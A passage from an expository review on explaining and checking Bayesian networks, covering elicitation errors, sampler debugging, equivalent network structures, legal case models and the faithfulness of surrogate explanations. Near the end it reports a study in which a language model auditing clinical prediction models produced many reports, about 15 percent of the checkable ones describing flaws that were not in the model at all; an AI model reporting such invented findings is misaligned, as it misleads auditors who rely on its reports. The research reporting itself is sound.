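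The best-documented error in HEPAR II was a probability estimated for the wrong population. *Knowledge Acquisition from Human Experts for Building Bayesian Network Models* (Oniśko, 2007) describes how a liver specialist supplied 370 probabilities for the network in about ten hours. For the probability that a man under 30 has functional hyperbilirubinaemia, an excess of the pigment bilirubin in the blood, the specialist gave 0.8. This turned out to describe men in the hospital, but the network was supposed to describe the general population, for which the corrected figure was 0.1.

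Oniśko found this error by talking to the specialist and does not credit any display, despite knowing Elvira well. (A publication list at Politechnika Białostocka includes a 2006 paper by Lacave, Oniśko and Díez on debugging with it.) The colours would probably not have helped, because the arrow is red if young men are at higher risk than other people, whether their risk is 0.8 or 0.1.

Rephrasing the questions did help. Oniśko asked the specialist to imagine a tram with 100 passengers and say how many of them abused alcohol. When the specialist gave a probability of 0.3 that a patient with gallstones has elevated amylase, an enzyme, Oniśko asked whether that meant 30 percent of such patients. The specialist often reconsidered and changed the number. Statisticians who simulate data from their priors rely on the same idea, that people judge cases better than parameters.

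Readers can miss an error even when a display shows it clearly. In the table for bleeding that Oniśko prints, the probability is 0.0 for patients whose platelets and clotting test are both normal. If this is an exact zero rather than a rounded one, the network rules out bleeding in these patients, and no further finding can change that. A reader has to know what a zero does in Bayes' theorem to realize that this is a problem.

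These reports show that displays can expose faults, but not how often they do. The reports don't count the faults the displays missed, or compare using Elvira with reading the tables. Most of them come from people who developed Elvira or worked with its developers.

### Watching the sampler at work

Nussbaumer and colleagues did make such a comparison, for models written as programs. They studied faults in the inference rather than in the assumptions. Sometimes the random samples a program draws don't represent the posterior, but the program can still finish without an error message and print a posterior that looks normal.

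Analysts normally have to wait until sampling is over to check for problems, and then look through many plots. Four runs of a model with ten unknown quantities produce 40 plots of each type. A tool called InferLog Holmes displays the samples next to the code as they arrive. It also shows a graph of the model and lists warnings, each with a likely cause and often a suggested fix.

They tested it on eight students, seven researchers and three practitioners, who all knew some probabilistic programming. Each person had up to 30 minutes for each of three faulty programs:

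- A linear regression had a badly chosen step size, which sets how far the sampler tries to move at a time.
- A model from psychology had unused variables, a bad step size, and too few samples.
- A model of how much coaching raises test scores in eight schools was written in a form that the sampler handles badly, and the sampler had too little time to settle before it began recording.

The form of the schools model matters because one of its parameters, τ, sets how much the effect of coaching varies between schools. If τ is close to zero, the eight effects must be nearly equal, and the sampler can only take tiny steps. If τ is large, it needs big steps. The plausible values form a funnel, and a sampler with a fixed step size tends to miss the narrow end. The remedy is to write each school's effect as

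θ = μ + τ × Z

where μ is the average effect and Z has a standard normal prior. The assumptions are the same as before, but the sampler now explores Z, whose scale doesn't depend on τ.

Everyone worked on their first program without InferLog Holmes, using any other tools they liked, and could use InferLog Holmes for the other two. The order of the programs was random.

| Program | Problems fixed without the tool | Problems fixed with the tool |
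|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 67% | 92% |
| Psychology model | 6% | 69% |
| Eight schools | 6% | 75% |

The difference for the regression could be due to chance, but for the two harder programs it is very large. The 6 percent in each row means that one of six people fixed one of three problems. People also had an 83 percent chance of detecting a problem within five minutes with the tool, compared with 6 percent without it.

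Practice may explain some of this, because everyone worked on the first program without the tool and used it afterward. Nussbaumer and colleagues allowed for learning in a statistical model and still estimated that the tool raised the chance of solving a problem by 39 to 49 percentage points, depending on the program. But because no one worked in the opposite order, the data can't separate the tool's effect from what people learned during the first program. Half an hour of practice without feedback is unlikely to explain a rise from 6 to 75 percent, though, so the tool probably caused most of it.

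It is less clear that the display caused the effect. The tool has a warning for most of the planted faults, and the researchers acknowledge that this overlap may have made the effect larger than it would be in real work. For the funnel, the warning identifies the line of code and gives a replacement. One participant who saw it said, "Well let's try it out, when the tool says that." In that case the software detected the error, and the person only had to follow the warning. The researchers didn't test the plots without the warnings.

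All three programs were faulty, although the researchers told participants that a program might have no problem. The study therefore can't show how often the warnings would lead people to "repair" a program that works. Four of the 18 participants said they had felt misled by warnings while the sampler was running. The INSITE trial has the opposite limitation: its network was always right, so it can't show whether people would catch a wrong one.

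Such a tool also doesn't test the model's assumptions. The treatment program with the bathtub prior would probably pass every check, because a sampler can draw good samples from the posterior even when the model's assumptions are unreasonable.

### Visible formulas and missed mistakes

A well-known earlier set of experiments did include cases where the model was badly wrong. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues (2021) asked 3,800 people to estimate the prices of New York apartments with the help of a simple statistical model. Everyone saw the same predicted prices, but only some people also saw the model's formula, which used either two or eight features of the apartment.

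People who saw the formula with two features were better at working out what the model would predict for another apartment, so they understood it better. But they didn't follow its predictions more closely, and people who saw a formula were worse at noticing and correcting the model's large mistakes. In one of these, the model overpriced an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The researchers suspect that the formula gave people too much to take in, leaving them less attention for the odd apartment.

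This is a serious problem for the view that displaying a model makes it transparent, if transparency is supposed to protect people from errors. But it doesn't show that displays always make things worse. The participants were members of the public who had no reason to doubt the formula, and the mistakes came from unusual apartments, not from a wrong number in the formula. A liver specialist checking a network for faults arrow by arrow has a very different task.

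In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025), 308 people answered factual questions with a language model's help. They relied more on the model's answers when these came with explanations, whether the answers were correct or not. They relied less on incorrect answers when the model also gave sources or when the explanation contradicted itself.

These explanations were text written by a model, not displays of its probabilities, so the comparison with Bayesian networks is loose. Still, a contradiction in an explanation, much like a blue arrow where an expert expected a red one, lets people see that something is wrong even if they don't know the right answer. A source gives them something outside the model to check the answer against. A consistent explanation without sources provides neither, and it seems to increase people's trust without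 helping them tell right answers from wrong ones.

### Errors that show and errors that do not

The lung cancer network can illustrate what this means for the errors themselves. Here are three ways in which it could be wrong:

| Error | Findings | Probability of cancer in the faulty network | Correct probability | Arrows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone swapped the two X-ray probabilities | Positive X-ray | 0.3% | 5.0% | one turns blue |
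| All four cancer risks are ten times too high | Positive X-ray | 37% | 5.0% | all red |
| The network leaves out a lung infection | Positive X-ray, shortness of breath | 10.3% | 5.4% | all red |

The swapped numbers are easy to catch because the arrow has the wrong colour, and any doctor would object when entering a positive X-ray makes the bar for cancer shorter. An absurd prior is just as easy to catch if someone simulates data from it. The doctor would not understand a sampler failure, but software can detect many such failures automatically, for example by checking whether several runs agree.

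The inflated risks are harder to notice. They could easily arise if a specialist had hospital patients in mind for every estimate, as HEPAR II's expert did for one. All the risks are wrong by the same factor, so they are consistent with each other and every influence has the right direction. Prior odds on the first line of a balance sheet might alert someone who knows how common lung cancer is in the general population, but a colleague at the specialist's hospital would probably find them reasonable.

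In the example of the infection, every number in the tables is correct. Suppose the infection causes both shadows on the X-ray and shortness of breath. Among patients without cancer, 20 percent have a positive X-ray and 30 percent are breathless, as in the tables. But the same people tend to have both, so 60 percent of those with a positive X-ray are breathless. The network has no node for the infection and treats the two findings as separate pieces of evidence. A balance sheet would list the shortness of breath as 1.1 bits of evidence, but it is worth only 0.1 bits once the doctor knows about the X-ray. The balance sheet would describe the network accurately and make the network's mistake more persuasive.

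A specialist might think of the infection unprompted, and the INSITE trial gives weak evidence that explanations encourage such thoughts, but nothing in the display looks wrong. A mistaken assumption behind many of the numbers can be just as hard to see. For 25 of HEPAR II's nodes, Oniśko used a shortcut called a noisy-OR gate. The specialist gives one number for each cause and one for all causes outside the model, and the software fills in the rest of the table by assuming that the causes act independently. If a drug alone caused nausea in 20 percent of patients, alcohol alone in 30 percent, and nothing else did, the table would put the figure for both at 1 − 0.8 × 0.7, or 44 percent. If alcohol makes the drug more toxic, 44 percent is too low, but on the screen it looks the same as a number that the specialist had considered.

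Oniśko addressed this before there was a table to display, by asking the specialist to imagine two patients taking drugs that can damage the liver, one who abuses alcohol and one who doesn't. The specialist then said whether the drugs would be significantly more or less likely to affect the drinker. If so, the shortcut could not be used.

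## Do the data single out the structure on display?

Even comparing a network with data may not show whether it is right, because several networks often fit the data equally well. A display shows only one of them, so its structure looks like a finding about the world, although someone chose part of it.

Two nodes are enough to show this. In the lung cancer network, the arrow runs from cancer to the X-ray, so cancer has a prior (0.0116) and the X-ray has a table (0.90 positive with cancer, 0.20 without). A modeller could turn the arrow around. The X-ray would then need a prior, which is 0.208 for a positive result. Cancer would need a table, with a probability of 0.050 after a positive X-ray and 0.0015 after a negative one. Multiplying these numbers gives the probability of each type of patient:

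| Patient | Cancer → X-ray | X-ray → cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer, positive X-ray | 0.0116 × 0.90 = 0.0104 | 0.208 × 0.050 = 0.0104 |
| Cancer, negative X-ray | 0.0116 × 0.10 = 0.0012 | 0.792 × 0.0015 = 0.0012 |
| No cancer, positive X-ray | 0.9884 × 0.20 = 0.198 | 0.208 × 0.950 = 0.198 |
| No cancer, negative X-ray | 0.9884 × 0.80 = 0.791 | 0.792 × 0.9985 = 0.791 |

The two networks have the same joint distribution, so they give every patient the same posterior, and no number of patient records could be evidence for one over the other.

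### When two networks are equivalent

Verma and Pearl (1990), in *Equivalence and Synthesis of Causal Models*, give the general rule. Two networks can represent exactly the same distributions if they meet two conditions, and only then:

- They link the same pairs of nodes, whichever way the arrows point.
- They have the same unlinked common effects. An unlinked common effect is a node where two arrows meet, coming from nodes that have no link between them.

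For example, if one arrow connects smoking and cancer and another connects cancer and the X-ray, the two arrows can point in four ways. Three of these are equivalent: both arrows to the right, both to the left, or both outward from cancer. In all three, smoking and the X-ray result are independent once we know whether the patient has cancer. If both arrows point at cancer, knowing this can make them dependent instead, and data can reveal that difference.

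Cancer is an unlinked common effect in the five-node network, because pollution and smoking both have arrows to it but no link to each other. Reversing either arrow would remove this pattern. Reversing the arrow from cancer to the X-ray would create new patterns of the same kind, because the X-ray would become a parent of cancer with no link to pollution or smoking. The same is true of the arrow from cancer to shortness of breath. So none of the four arrows in the full network is arbitrary, although the arrow between cancer and the X-ray is arbitrary in the two-node network.

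A modeller could reverse that arrow by also adding arrows from pollution and smoking to the X-ray. The new network would give the same probabilities but need 16 numbers instead of ten. Anyone who prefers the smaller network has to assume that the independence in the data comes from missing links and not from influences that happen to cancel out exactly. Verma and Pearl cite an argument by Spirtes and colleagues that such coincidences almost never occur.

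The result also depends on which other variables are in the dataset. If the clinic had no records of pollution, cancer would no longer appear as the common effect of two unlinked causes, and four networks would fit the data equally well. In one of them, arrows run from the X-ray to cancer and from cancer to smoking. Pollution records therefore help to settle the direction of the arrow between smoking and cancer, which few readers would guess from the picture.

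Even with pollution on record, the clinic would need many patients to identify the structure. The telltale pattern, explaining away, shows up almost only among people with cancer. Of 1,000 patients, about 12 have cancer, and about three of those live in high pollution, which is too few to estimate what share of such patients smoke. With 10,000 patients, the pattern would usually be clear.

### Arrows that look like causes

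Equivalent networks give the same probabilities when a finding is observed, but can give different ones when somebody intervenes. Suppose a technician swaps a patient's X-ray for a negative one. The probability of cancer stays at 1.16 percent if the arrow from cancer to the X-ray is causal, but falls to 0.15 percent if the reversed arrow is. Nobody would believe the reversed arrow here, because an X-ray result doesn't cause cancer. Most people don't have comparable knowledge of how 20,000 genes affect one another.

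A slide headed "Beware of the DAG!" in Silja Renooij's *Surfing the waves of explanation* points out that networks with different causal interpretations can represent the same distribution. (A DAG, or directed acyclic graph, is a set of nodes and arrows without cycles.) *Generative Flow Networks* (2025) goes further and denies that the arrows' directions have any causal interpretation. The joint distribution alone doesn't give them one, but a specialist who draws an arrow from cancer to the X-ray is correctly claiming that tumours cause shadows.

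*A comparison of graphical methods* (Dawid, Dotto and colleagues, 2024) lists four things an arrow can express, namely order in time, relevance, probabilistic dependence and causation. Software rarely states which applies. When a manager at Bloomberg clicks on one answer in the survey network, the bars show what else is typical of engineers who gave that answer. The manager probably wants to know what would happen if the firm changed that working condition, which the bars don't show.

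The ambiguity between equivalent networks does little harm when explaining a posterior. Equivalent networks have the same paths, and the same findings block them, so an evidence balance sheet would be identical in all of them. Only a causal sentence attached to a path, such as "the positive X-ray leads to cancer", would be wrong.

In *Lower Bounds on the Size of Markov Equivalence Classes*, Jahn, Eberhardt and Schulman (2025) prove that random networks with few arrows almost always have an enormous number of equivalents. Useful networks usually have few arrows too. For small graphs, the average class of equivalents has fewer than four members, but they point out that such averages count every possible graph equally, and most possible graphs are dense with arrows.

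The main step of the proof is that an arrow is reversible if it runs from a node without parents to a node with no other parent. If a network has 20 such arrows and no two of them share a node, a modeller can reverse each one independently, which gives at least 2²⁰ (about a million) equivalent networks. So the networks that are easiest to read also tend to have the most arbitrary arrows. Jahn and colleagues show that if the data may have hidden common causes, equivalent networks can even differ in which nodes they link.

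### Showing more than one network

A display can represent all the equivalent networks in a single graph. Verma and Pearl's "completed pattern" has an arrowhead only where every equivalent network has it, and shows the other links as plain lines. *Learning DAGs without imposing acyclicity* (2020) describes the same graph under its current name, the CPDAG, and several widely used learning algorithms produce it. For the five-node lung cancer network, the pattern has all four arrowheads. If the pollution node is removed, the pattern has three plain lines that meet at cancer.

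Plain lines are accurate but easy to misread. There are eight ways to put arrowheads on those three lines, but only four belong to the class, because two arrows into cancer would create a new common effect. A reader who chose each direction separately could easily end up with a network that doesn't fit the data.

*Towards Realistic Models of Change* (2026) interprets the remaining arrowheads as the cause-effect relations that all the candidate structures share. This interpretation holds only if the dataset contains every common cause. In the earlier example of the omitted lung infection, enough data would reveal an extra link between the X-ray and shortness of breath. The pattern would show this link as a plain line, which fits a hidden infection or a direct influence in either direction.

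A pattern shows what would remain uncertain with unlimited data. To show the uncertainty from having only a few hundred cases, software can draw many random samples from the dataset, learn a network from each, and count how often each link recurs. For every pair of nodes, the R package *bnlearn* reports the share of networks that link them and the share of those links that point one way. It can draw the more frequent links as thicker arrows, so a reader can easily tell a link that appears in 98 percent of the networks from one that appears in 55 percent.

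But a link can also recur because of something arbitrary, such as the order of the columns in the dataset. *The Impact of Variable Ordering on Bayesian Network Structure Learning* (2022) measured how much this order affects the learned graph. The effect varied between networks, but it was often stronger than that of the sample size, the scoring method or the algorithm's settings. The most affected algorithm was hill climbing, which starts with no arrows and repeatedly makes the single change that most improves the score.

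Equivalence explains how this can happen. When hill climbing adds its first arrow, both directions usually get the same score, so the program has to break the tie, for example by column order. With plenty of lung cancer data, the first link would join cancer and the X-ray. If the program pointed it at cancer, the best next step would be an arrow from cancer to smoking, which is also the wrong way round. Correcting this later may require several reversals at once, but the algorithm makes only one change at a time.

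Resampling alone wouldn't expose the mistake. If the columns stay in the same order, the program breaks the tie the same way in every sample, so the arbitrary arrow appears in nearly all the networks and would look like the most certain thing on the screen. Shuffling the columns for each sample, or converting each network to its pattern before counting, solves this, and *bnlearn* offers both. *Stable Structure Learning with HC-Stable and Tabu-Stable Algorithms* (2025) suggests that averaging over many graphs may let such effects cancel out. It also found that PC-Stable, which was designed to depend less on order, was still considerably unstable.

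Experiments can settle the direction of an arrow when records can't. In the clinic without pollution data, swapping X-rays at random would show that the X-ray doesn't affect cancer, which rules out one of the four networks. Randomly assigning smokers to a programme for quitting would be far more useful, because it could fix all three arrows. If the programme lowered the rate of cancer, the arrow between smoking and cancer would have to point at cancer. None of the four networks has two arrows pointing at cancer, so the other two arrows would have to point away from it. For many questions, such as why someone committed a crime, no experiment is possible.

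The remaining option is to rely on subject experts. Any doctor can reject an arrow from the X-ray to cancer without a trial. This works well where experts agree, but they often have to decide much more than the direction of a few arrows.

### One crime, several networks

A model's structure is hard to check in criminal cases, because experts have to choose the nodes as well as the arrows and have no dataset of similar cases to check their choices against. Dutch courts have faced several attempts to calculate the probability of guilt in a whole case. *A new use case for argumentation support tools* (Prakken, 2018) describes two in which the court appointed Prakken to assess the prosecution expert's report.

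The first was the Breda Six case, about the 1993 killing of a woman in her son's restaurant. Frans Alkemade, a climate physicist, put the probability that at least one of the six suspects was involved at 99.7 percent. The second case was about a series of small fires in the town of Oosterland. Alkemade put the probability that the suspect was involved in several of them at 99.8 percent or more.

Both calculations multiplied the prior odds by a separate ratio for each piece of evidence. This is equivalent to a network with an arrow from guilt to each item and no arrows between items. Prakken objected that Alkemade gave no arguments for these independence assumptions. Omitting arrows can matter as much here as it did for Sam the swimmer's two samples, because a second witness who only repeats the first adds no evidence.

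Prakken also expected different analysts to produce quite different models of the same case. Both courts disregarded Alkemade's conclusions, although they convicted all six suspects in Breda and found the Oosterland suspect guilty of seven of the 16 remaining fires. Mackor (2025) reports in *Bayesian Modelling of Criminal Cases as a Whole* that the Breda court referred to "considerable differences of opinion among experts" about which findings to include and how. In another case, the district court also disregarded a defence report implying that the suspect was probably innocent, and said it would have selected and assessed the evidence differently.

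A later court rejected the method, partly in the belief that it assumes all evidence is independent. Mackor rightly replies that only the simplified version does. A Bayesian network can link two witnesses who have talked to each other, and the modeller has to consider whether they did when drawing it. But Mackor accepts that there is "no single correct, true or best" network for a case, only one that its makers can explain and defend. Mackor therefore wants judges to draw networks themselves while they deliberate, with an adviser's help, because an outside expert who chose the evidence and the links would in effect be doing the judges' job.

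### Two models side by side

In *Modelling Competing Legal Arguments using Bayesian Model Comparison and Averaging* (2019), Neil, Fenton and colleagues think each side should keep its own network. In their invented murder case, the prosecution's network includes a threat, an eyewitness and DNA from the scene. The defence's network leaves out all three and includes an alibi from the defendant's partner and a friendship with the victim. The probability of guilt is 99.9 percent in the prosecution's network and 0.14 percent in the defence's.

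Someone who has to decide between them, such as a judge, can weight each network by how well it predicts the facts:

weight of a network ∝ prior trust in it × probability of all the facts according to it

Here the judge starts with a trust of 0.8 in the prosecution's network and 0.2 in the defence's. The facts have a probability of 0.33 under the first and 0.05 under the second, so the weights become 96.4 and 3.6 percent, and the averaged probability of guilt is 96 percent. Cross-examination then shows that the eyewitness had failed to pick out the defendant in an identity parade, and that security footage seems to show the defendant at the cinema. This footage was extremely improbable under the prosecution's network, so that network's weight drops sharply and the probability of guilt falls below 0.1 percent.

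This is a good way to show disagreement about structure, provided that the display includes both networks and not just the average. A juror who saw only "96 percent" would not learn that one of the two models pointed to innocence.

The weights also depend on how people draw the nodes. Neil and colleagues suggest giving each fact that a side ignores a probability of one half. The defence ignores four facts, so its network can't score above one in 16. Two of the four are that the DNA evidence came from the scene and that it matched the defendant. If the prosecution had drawn these two as one node, the limit would have been one in eight. A judge can choose other values for ignored facts, but must first notice the problem. Neil and colleagues also warn that if neither network is right, the averaged result could be "terribly misleading".

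Even the type of diagram is a choice. Dawid and colleagues represented evidence from the first trial for the murder of Meredith Kercher in Perugia with three types of diagram. A Wigmore chart shows how arguments support each other, a Bayesian network shows how variables depend on each other, and a chain event graph shows the possible sequences of events. They recommend these for lawyers, forensic scientists and the police respectively.

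### Leaving out the numbers

Much of the criticism in court concerned invented numbers, so some researchers have proposed showing judges only the graph. Hampson and van Leeuwen (2026) tried this in *Investigating the value of qualitative Bayesian networks of complete cases*. Each read the same Dutch appeal verdict about an armed supermarket robbery, drew a network of it without numbers, and then filled in the probability tables.

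| | First modeller | Second modeller |
|---|---|---|
| Nodes without numbers | 23 | 52 |
| Links without numbers | 29 | 57 |
| Nodes with numbers | 24 | 52 |
| Links with numbers | 25 | 56 |
| Total time | 3.1 hours | 9.5 hours |

The first modeller grouped the evidence under motive, opportunity, the gun and the car. The second followed the story in order, with one layer for what the robber did, another for what the defendant did, and nodes between them for whether they were the same person. The networks differ in size partly because the first modeller used a free version of the software that limited network size, and partly because two trained people read the same document differently.

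Neither modeller found a definite fallacy in the verdict, but drawing the graphs helped both find gaps in it. For instance, the court treated a phone signal near the crime scene as evidence without considering that the defendant might have been at home nearby.

But the graphs changed as soon as the modellers had to fill in the tables. While entering probabilities, the first modeller realized that the network needed a node for whether the robber's gun was gold, and removed a link between two eyewitnesses. The second kept the same number of nodes but added, removed or reversed 16 links. Both said that the numbers had prompted these changes, not the extra time they had spent on the case. This is unconfirmed, because nobody spent the same time on a graph without adding numbers. Still, the changes count against the idea that a graph alone avoids the subjective part of the model, because the modellers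 had to invent probabilities to find out what they meant by their own nodes and arrows.

Hampson and van Leeuwen left the probabilities for later publications, so it is not yet clear whether the two networks give different probabilities of the defendant's guilt or differ only in how they represent the case.

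## Does the display show what produced the output?

An explanation is faithful to the degree that it matches what actually produced the output. Several networks may fit the same data or the same verdict, but only one of them produced the answer on the screen. Faithfulness seems easy to guarantee for a Bayesian network, since the software calculates with the tables it displays. It is harder to guarantee when a readable model is used to explain an unreadable one, and hardest when someone infers beliefs from a neural network's activations.

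### An exact network and its arithmetic

The 5.0 percent chance of cancer after a positive X-ray is easiest to follow with counts of patients, but software usually calculates it differently. One common method is variable elimination, as described by Alonso Tubía (2023), in *Facilitating the Inference Interpretation in Bayesian Networks*. The program treats each table as a factor, a list with one number for every combination of certain nodes' states. It then removes the nodes that nobody asked about, one at a time. To remove a node, it multiplies all the factors that contain it and adds up the results over the node's states. For the probability of cancer given a positive X-ray, the steps could be:

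1. Enter the finding. From the X-ray table, keep only the numbers for a positive result: 0.90 with cancer and 0.20 without.
2. Remove dyspnoea. Its two probabilities add up to 1 with cancer (0.65 + 0.35) and also without (0.30 + 0.70), so the node drops out and changes nothing.
3. Remove pollution. This gives a cancer risk of 0.10 × 0.05 + 0.90 × 0.03 = 0.032 for smokers and 0.10 × 0.02 + 0.90 × 0.001 = 0.0029 for non-smokers.
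4. Remove smoking. The risk for all patients is 0.30 × 0.032 + 0.70 × 0.0029 = 0.0116, which leaves 0.9884 for no cancer.
5. Multiply by the numbers from step 1. This gives 0.0105 with cancer and 0.1977 without, and the first is 5.0 percent of the total.

An explanation for a doctor might point out that positive X-rays are 4.5 times as common with cancer as without, but that cancer is rare. The program never calculates that ratio, and the first node it removes is shortness of breath, which is irrelevant to this question.

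The program chooses the order of the steps to save time. Some orders create much larger intermediate tables than others, and since finding the best order is NP-hard, programs use rules of thumb. One rule is to always remove the node that shares factors with the fewest others. Dyspnoea shares a factor only with cancer, so it goes first. Pollution and smoking then tie, because each shares a factor with the other and with cancer. If the program removed smoking first, step 3 would produce a risk of 0.029 in high pollution and 0.0097 in low pollution, instead of separate risks for smokers and non-smokers. The answer would still be 5.0 percent. A doctor who watched the steps might think that the program compared smokers with non-smokers for a medical reason, but the comparison resulted only from how the program broke the tie.

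The computation also uses a different graph from the one displayed. Alonso Tubía notes that the only structural information the algorithm needs is an undirected graph linking any two nodes that share a factor. This graph links pollution and smoking because both appear in the cancer table. The displayed network doesn't link them, since they are independent before any findings are entered. The junction tree algorithm, which Babakov and colleagues describe as common where software has to respond in real time, starts from the same kind of undirected graph. It groups the nodes into overlapping clusters and passes numbers between them until they give the same probabilities for the nodes they share. Here, one cluster contains pollution, smoking and cancer, and two others each contain cancer and one of the symptoms.

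### Relations or procedure

Whether the doctor's explanation is faithful depends on what counts as the model's reasoning. It could be the relations between the tables, the findings and the answer, or the procedure the software used to compute the answer.

The case for saying that the relations produced the output is that every exact procedure gives the same answer. The order of elimination can't explain why the probability is 5 percent rather than 10, because changing the order wouldn't change the result. Lowering the X-ray's false-positive rate from 0.20 to 0.10 would raise the probability to 9.6 percent in any order, so that rate can be part of the explanation. Older work on explanation mostly takes this side. Lacave and Díez call it an interesting aspect of INSITE that its explanations don't depend on the algorithm. They also classify scenario-based explanations as aimed at comprehension,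 even though no inference program they discuss uses scenarios for inference.

But the people who evaluate a system also need to check its steps. Software has bugs, and an explanation that covers only the relations would miss them because it describes what the program should have done. Alonso Tubía also cites European data protection law, which gives people a right to a meaningful explanation of the logic behind an AI system. "Logic" could mean either the relations or the procedure. The pictures in the thesis are meant to help users follow the procedure by showing the steps that the exact algorithms take.

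The procedure matters most when the calculation is approximate, as it often has to be for large networks. One approximate method, likelihood weighting, generates random patients, gives them all a positive X-ray, and weights each one by 0.90 if the patient has cancer or 0.20 if not. Among 1,000 generated patients, about 12 would have cancer, and chance variation in that number could easily put the answer between 2 and 8 percent. If the screen showed 7 percent, the tables would not explain why, and the doctor would need to know about the sampling. For a different sampling method, Alonso Tubía added standard checks of whether the samples have stabilized, such as comparing several separate runs.

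When the calculation is exact, the relations between the nodes seem to be the right thing to explain. When it is approximate, the procedure also affects the output, so it has to be explained too. In the exact case, an explanation that traces a path through the nodes must match what the probability tables imply, but it doesn't have to follow the program's steps. Factor arguments are approximate, so they can fail to match the tables.

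A simple test in this case is to change a number presented as important in the explanation, recalculate, and see whether the answer moves as the explanation implies, then repeat this with a number that the explanation leaves out. Halving the false-positive rate should raise the probability of cancer to 9.6 percent, and changing the dyspnoea table should have no effect. This test would also expose a program that displayed one set of tables and calculated with another. Running a second exact algorithm on the same tables would help expose errors in the software.

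### A readable stand-in for an unreadable model

Suppose a hospital uses a neural network to predict cancer. Someone could run thousands of patients' data through it and fit a Bayesian network to the data and the predictions. The Bayesian network would be a surrogate, a readable model built to reproduce the answers of an opaque one. It would have the usual nodes, arrows and tables, but some of them would have nothing to do with the neural network. An arrow between pollution and smoking, for instance, would describe the patients, because the neural network predicts only cancer, not how its inputs are related.

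Researchers usually judge a surrogate by how well it agrees with its target. *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI* (2026) defines the disagreement as

D = average of [g(x) − f(x)]² over inputs x drawn from μ

where f(x) is the target's probability for input x, g(x) is the surrogate's, and μ is the distribution of inputs on which to compare them. Anyone who can query the target can estimate this without seeing its internals. The result depends on μ, though, and that leaves room for two models to agree for different reasons.

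The neural network might, for example, rely on nicotine stains on patients' fingers. After a positive X-ray, it would give patients with stains a 13 percent chance of cancer and the others 1.3 percent. The surrogate gives smokers 13 percent and non-smokers 1.3 percent. If 30 percent of patients have stains, and 99 out of 100 patients either have stains and smoke or have neither, the surrogate accounts for 95 percent of the variation in the network's answers. But it shows the wrong reason for those answers, so if a smoker scrubbed off the stains, the network's answer would drop to 1.3 percent while the surrogate's would stay at 13. On a test set made up only of smokers without stains and non-smokers with them, the two models would give different answers for every patient.

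A surrogate can also match a model's outputs but miss what makes the model accurate. In experiments from *Faithful to What?* (2025), linear surrogates closely approximated neural networks but predicted the real outcomes less well than the networks. In some cases the surrogates did worse than a linear model fitted directly to the data.

### Planting flaws to test a description

High agreement is therefore not enough. A better test is to put something into the model and see whether the description contains it. Liu and Yang (2026) did this in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries*, using data on 19,435 stroke patients. They trained eight models, including two neural networks, to predict death or dependency, and made three flawed copies of each. One copy underestimated the risk for a subgroup, such as elderly patients with very high blood pressure.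 Another reversed the effect of an established risk factor, and the third had an implausible jump at some value of age, blood pressure or time since the stroke. The flaws were large; the first would lower a risk of 50 percent to 27 percent.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra then audited all 32 models three times each. It could send data for invented patients to a model and see the predictions, but it had no access to the model's internals and nobody told it about planted flaws. It had to write a formula that reproduced the model and list any problems. The surrogates in this study were formulas, not Bayesian networks, but they raise the same questions.

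| Measure | GPT-6 Astra | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Average agreement with the audited models (R²) | 0.976 | 0.959 for an analyst's standard formula |
| Average agreement with the neural networks (R²) | 0.941 | 0.925 for the same kind of formula |
| Planted flaws found | 69 of 72 runs | all 24 flaws for a script written for the purpose |
| Terms in the formula (median) | 128 | 42 |

The formulas were faithful to what the models computed. The 69 detected flaws are stronger evidence of this than the R², because the researchers knew for certain what each flaw was. But GPT-6 Astra also reported many problems that nobody had planted. Of the 1,089 reports that a program could check, 60 percent failed. Liu and Yang later found that most of these described real features of the models that were too small to pass, mainly tiny steps in models built from decision trees. More seriously, 15 percent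 of the checkable reports described something that was not in the model at all, and a reader who had only the report could not have told these from the rest.

A formula with 128 terms is also probably too long to count as readable. The analyst's formula had a third as many terms and was nearly as accurate, so some of the extra faithfulness came from making the formula harder to read. Liu and Yang also gave GPT-6 Astra the weights of the two unflawed neural networks, but this raised R² only from 0.947 to 0.951. They added each flaw to a model's output instead of building it into the internal calculation, so the test covers what the models compute but not how they compute it.

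A faithful description of a model may not be true of patients, because models learn noise and a faithful surrogate reproduces it. GPT-6 Astra listed 601 unexpected relationships in the unflawed models, and only 11 percent held in patients who joined the trial later, compared with 6 percent of randomly chosen pairs of variables.

### Same answer, different reasons

The problem also arises, on a larger scale, with language models, because researchers often study an open model to learn about a closed one. In *Surrogate Fidelity*, Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) compared eleven models on 3,270 yes-or-no questions, each with a passage of text. For every pair of models, they measured how well one model's log-odds of "yes" predicted the other's (median r² 0.718). They then deleted one sentence at a time and measured how well the resulting changes in one model predicted those in the other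 (median r² 0.451). So models that agree on an answer often rely on different parts of the text.

The contrast is less sharp than it appears from these figures. For one pair, Llama 3-8B and GPT-4o, the r² for answers was 0.66 overall, but only 0.42 on questions whose correct answer was yes and 0.35 on those whose correct answer was no. Much of the agreement came from both models knowing the answers. When both were right, the gap between the two measures could reverse. This does not help the case for surrogates, because the agreement on answers was itself weaker than it looked. But these models were trained separately, and a surrogate fitted to its target might do better.

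Chlenski and colleagues also studied attention, the part of a language model that determines how much each token draws on earlier ones. People often display attention to show which parts of a text a model used. Attention patterns were very similar across the five open models, with a median r² of 0.904, but they barely predicted which sentences changed the answer (a median of 0.005 between open models). A display of attention would therefore look stable across models but be nearly useless for explaining their output.

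These two studies suggest how to test a surrogate. Its builders should compare it with the target on inputs for which rival explanations predict different answers, such as smokers with clean fingers. They should also delete or change inputs one at a time in both models, and plant known flaws in copies of the target. A surrogate that passed these tests would show which inputs the target's answers depend on and how. Someone would still have to examine the target's internal workings to show that it goes through the same intermediate steps as the surrogate.

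### A language model as narrator

A Bayesian network can do the calculation while a language model puts it into words. Fluent prose might give readers what lists of weights do not, but it might also describe a calculation that the network never did. Keppens tested this approach on networks for criminal evidence in *An exploratory study of hybrid explanation of Bayesian network derived likelihood ratios*. A finding's weight of evidence is the logarithm of its likelihood ratio.

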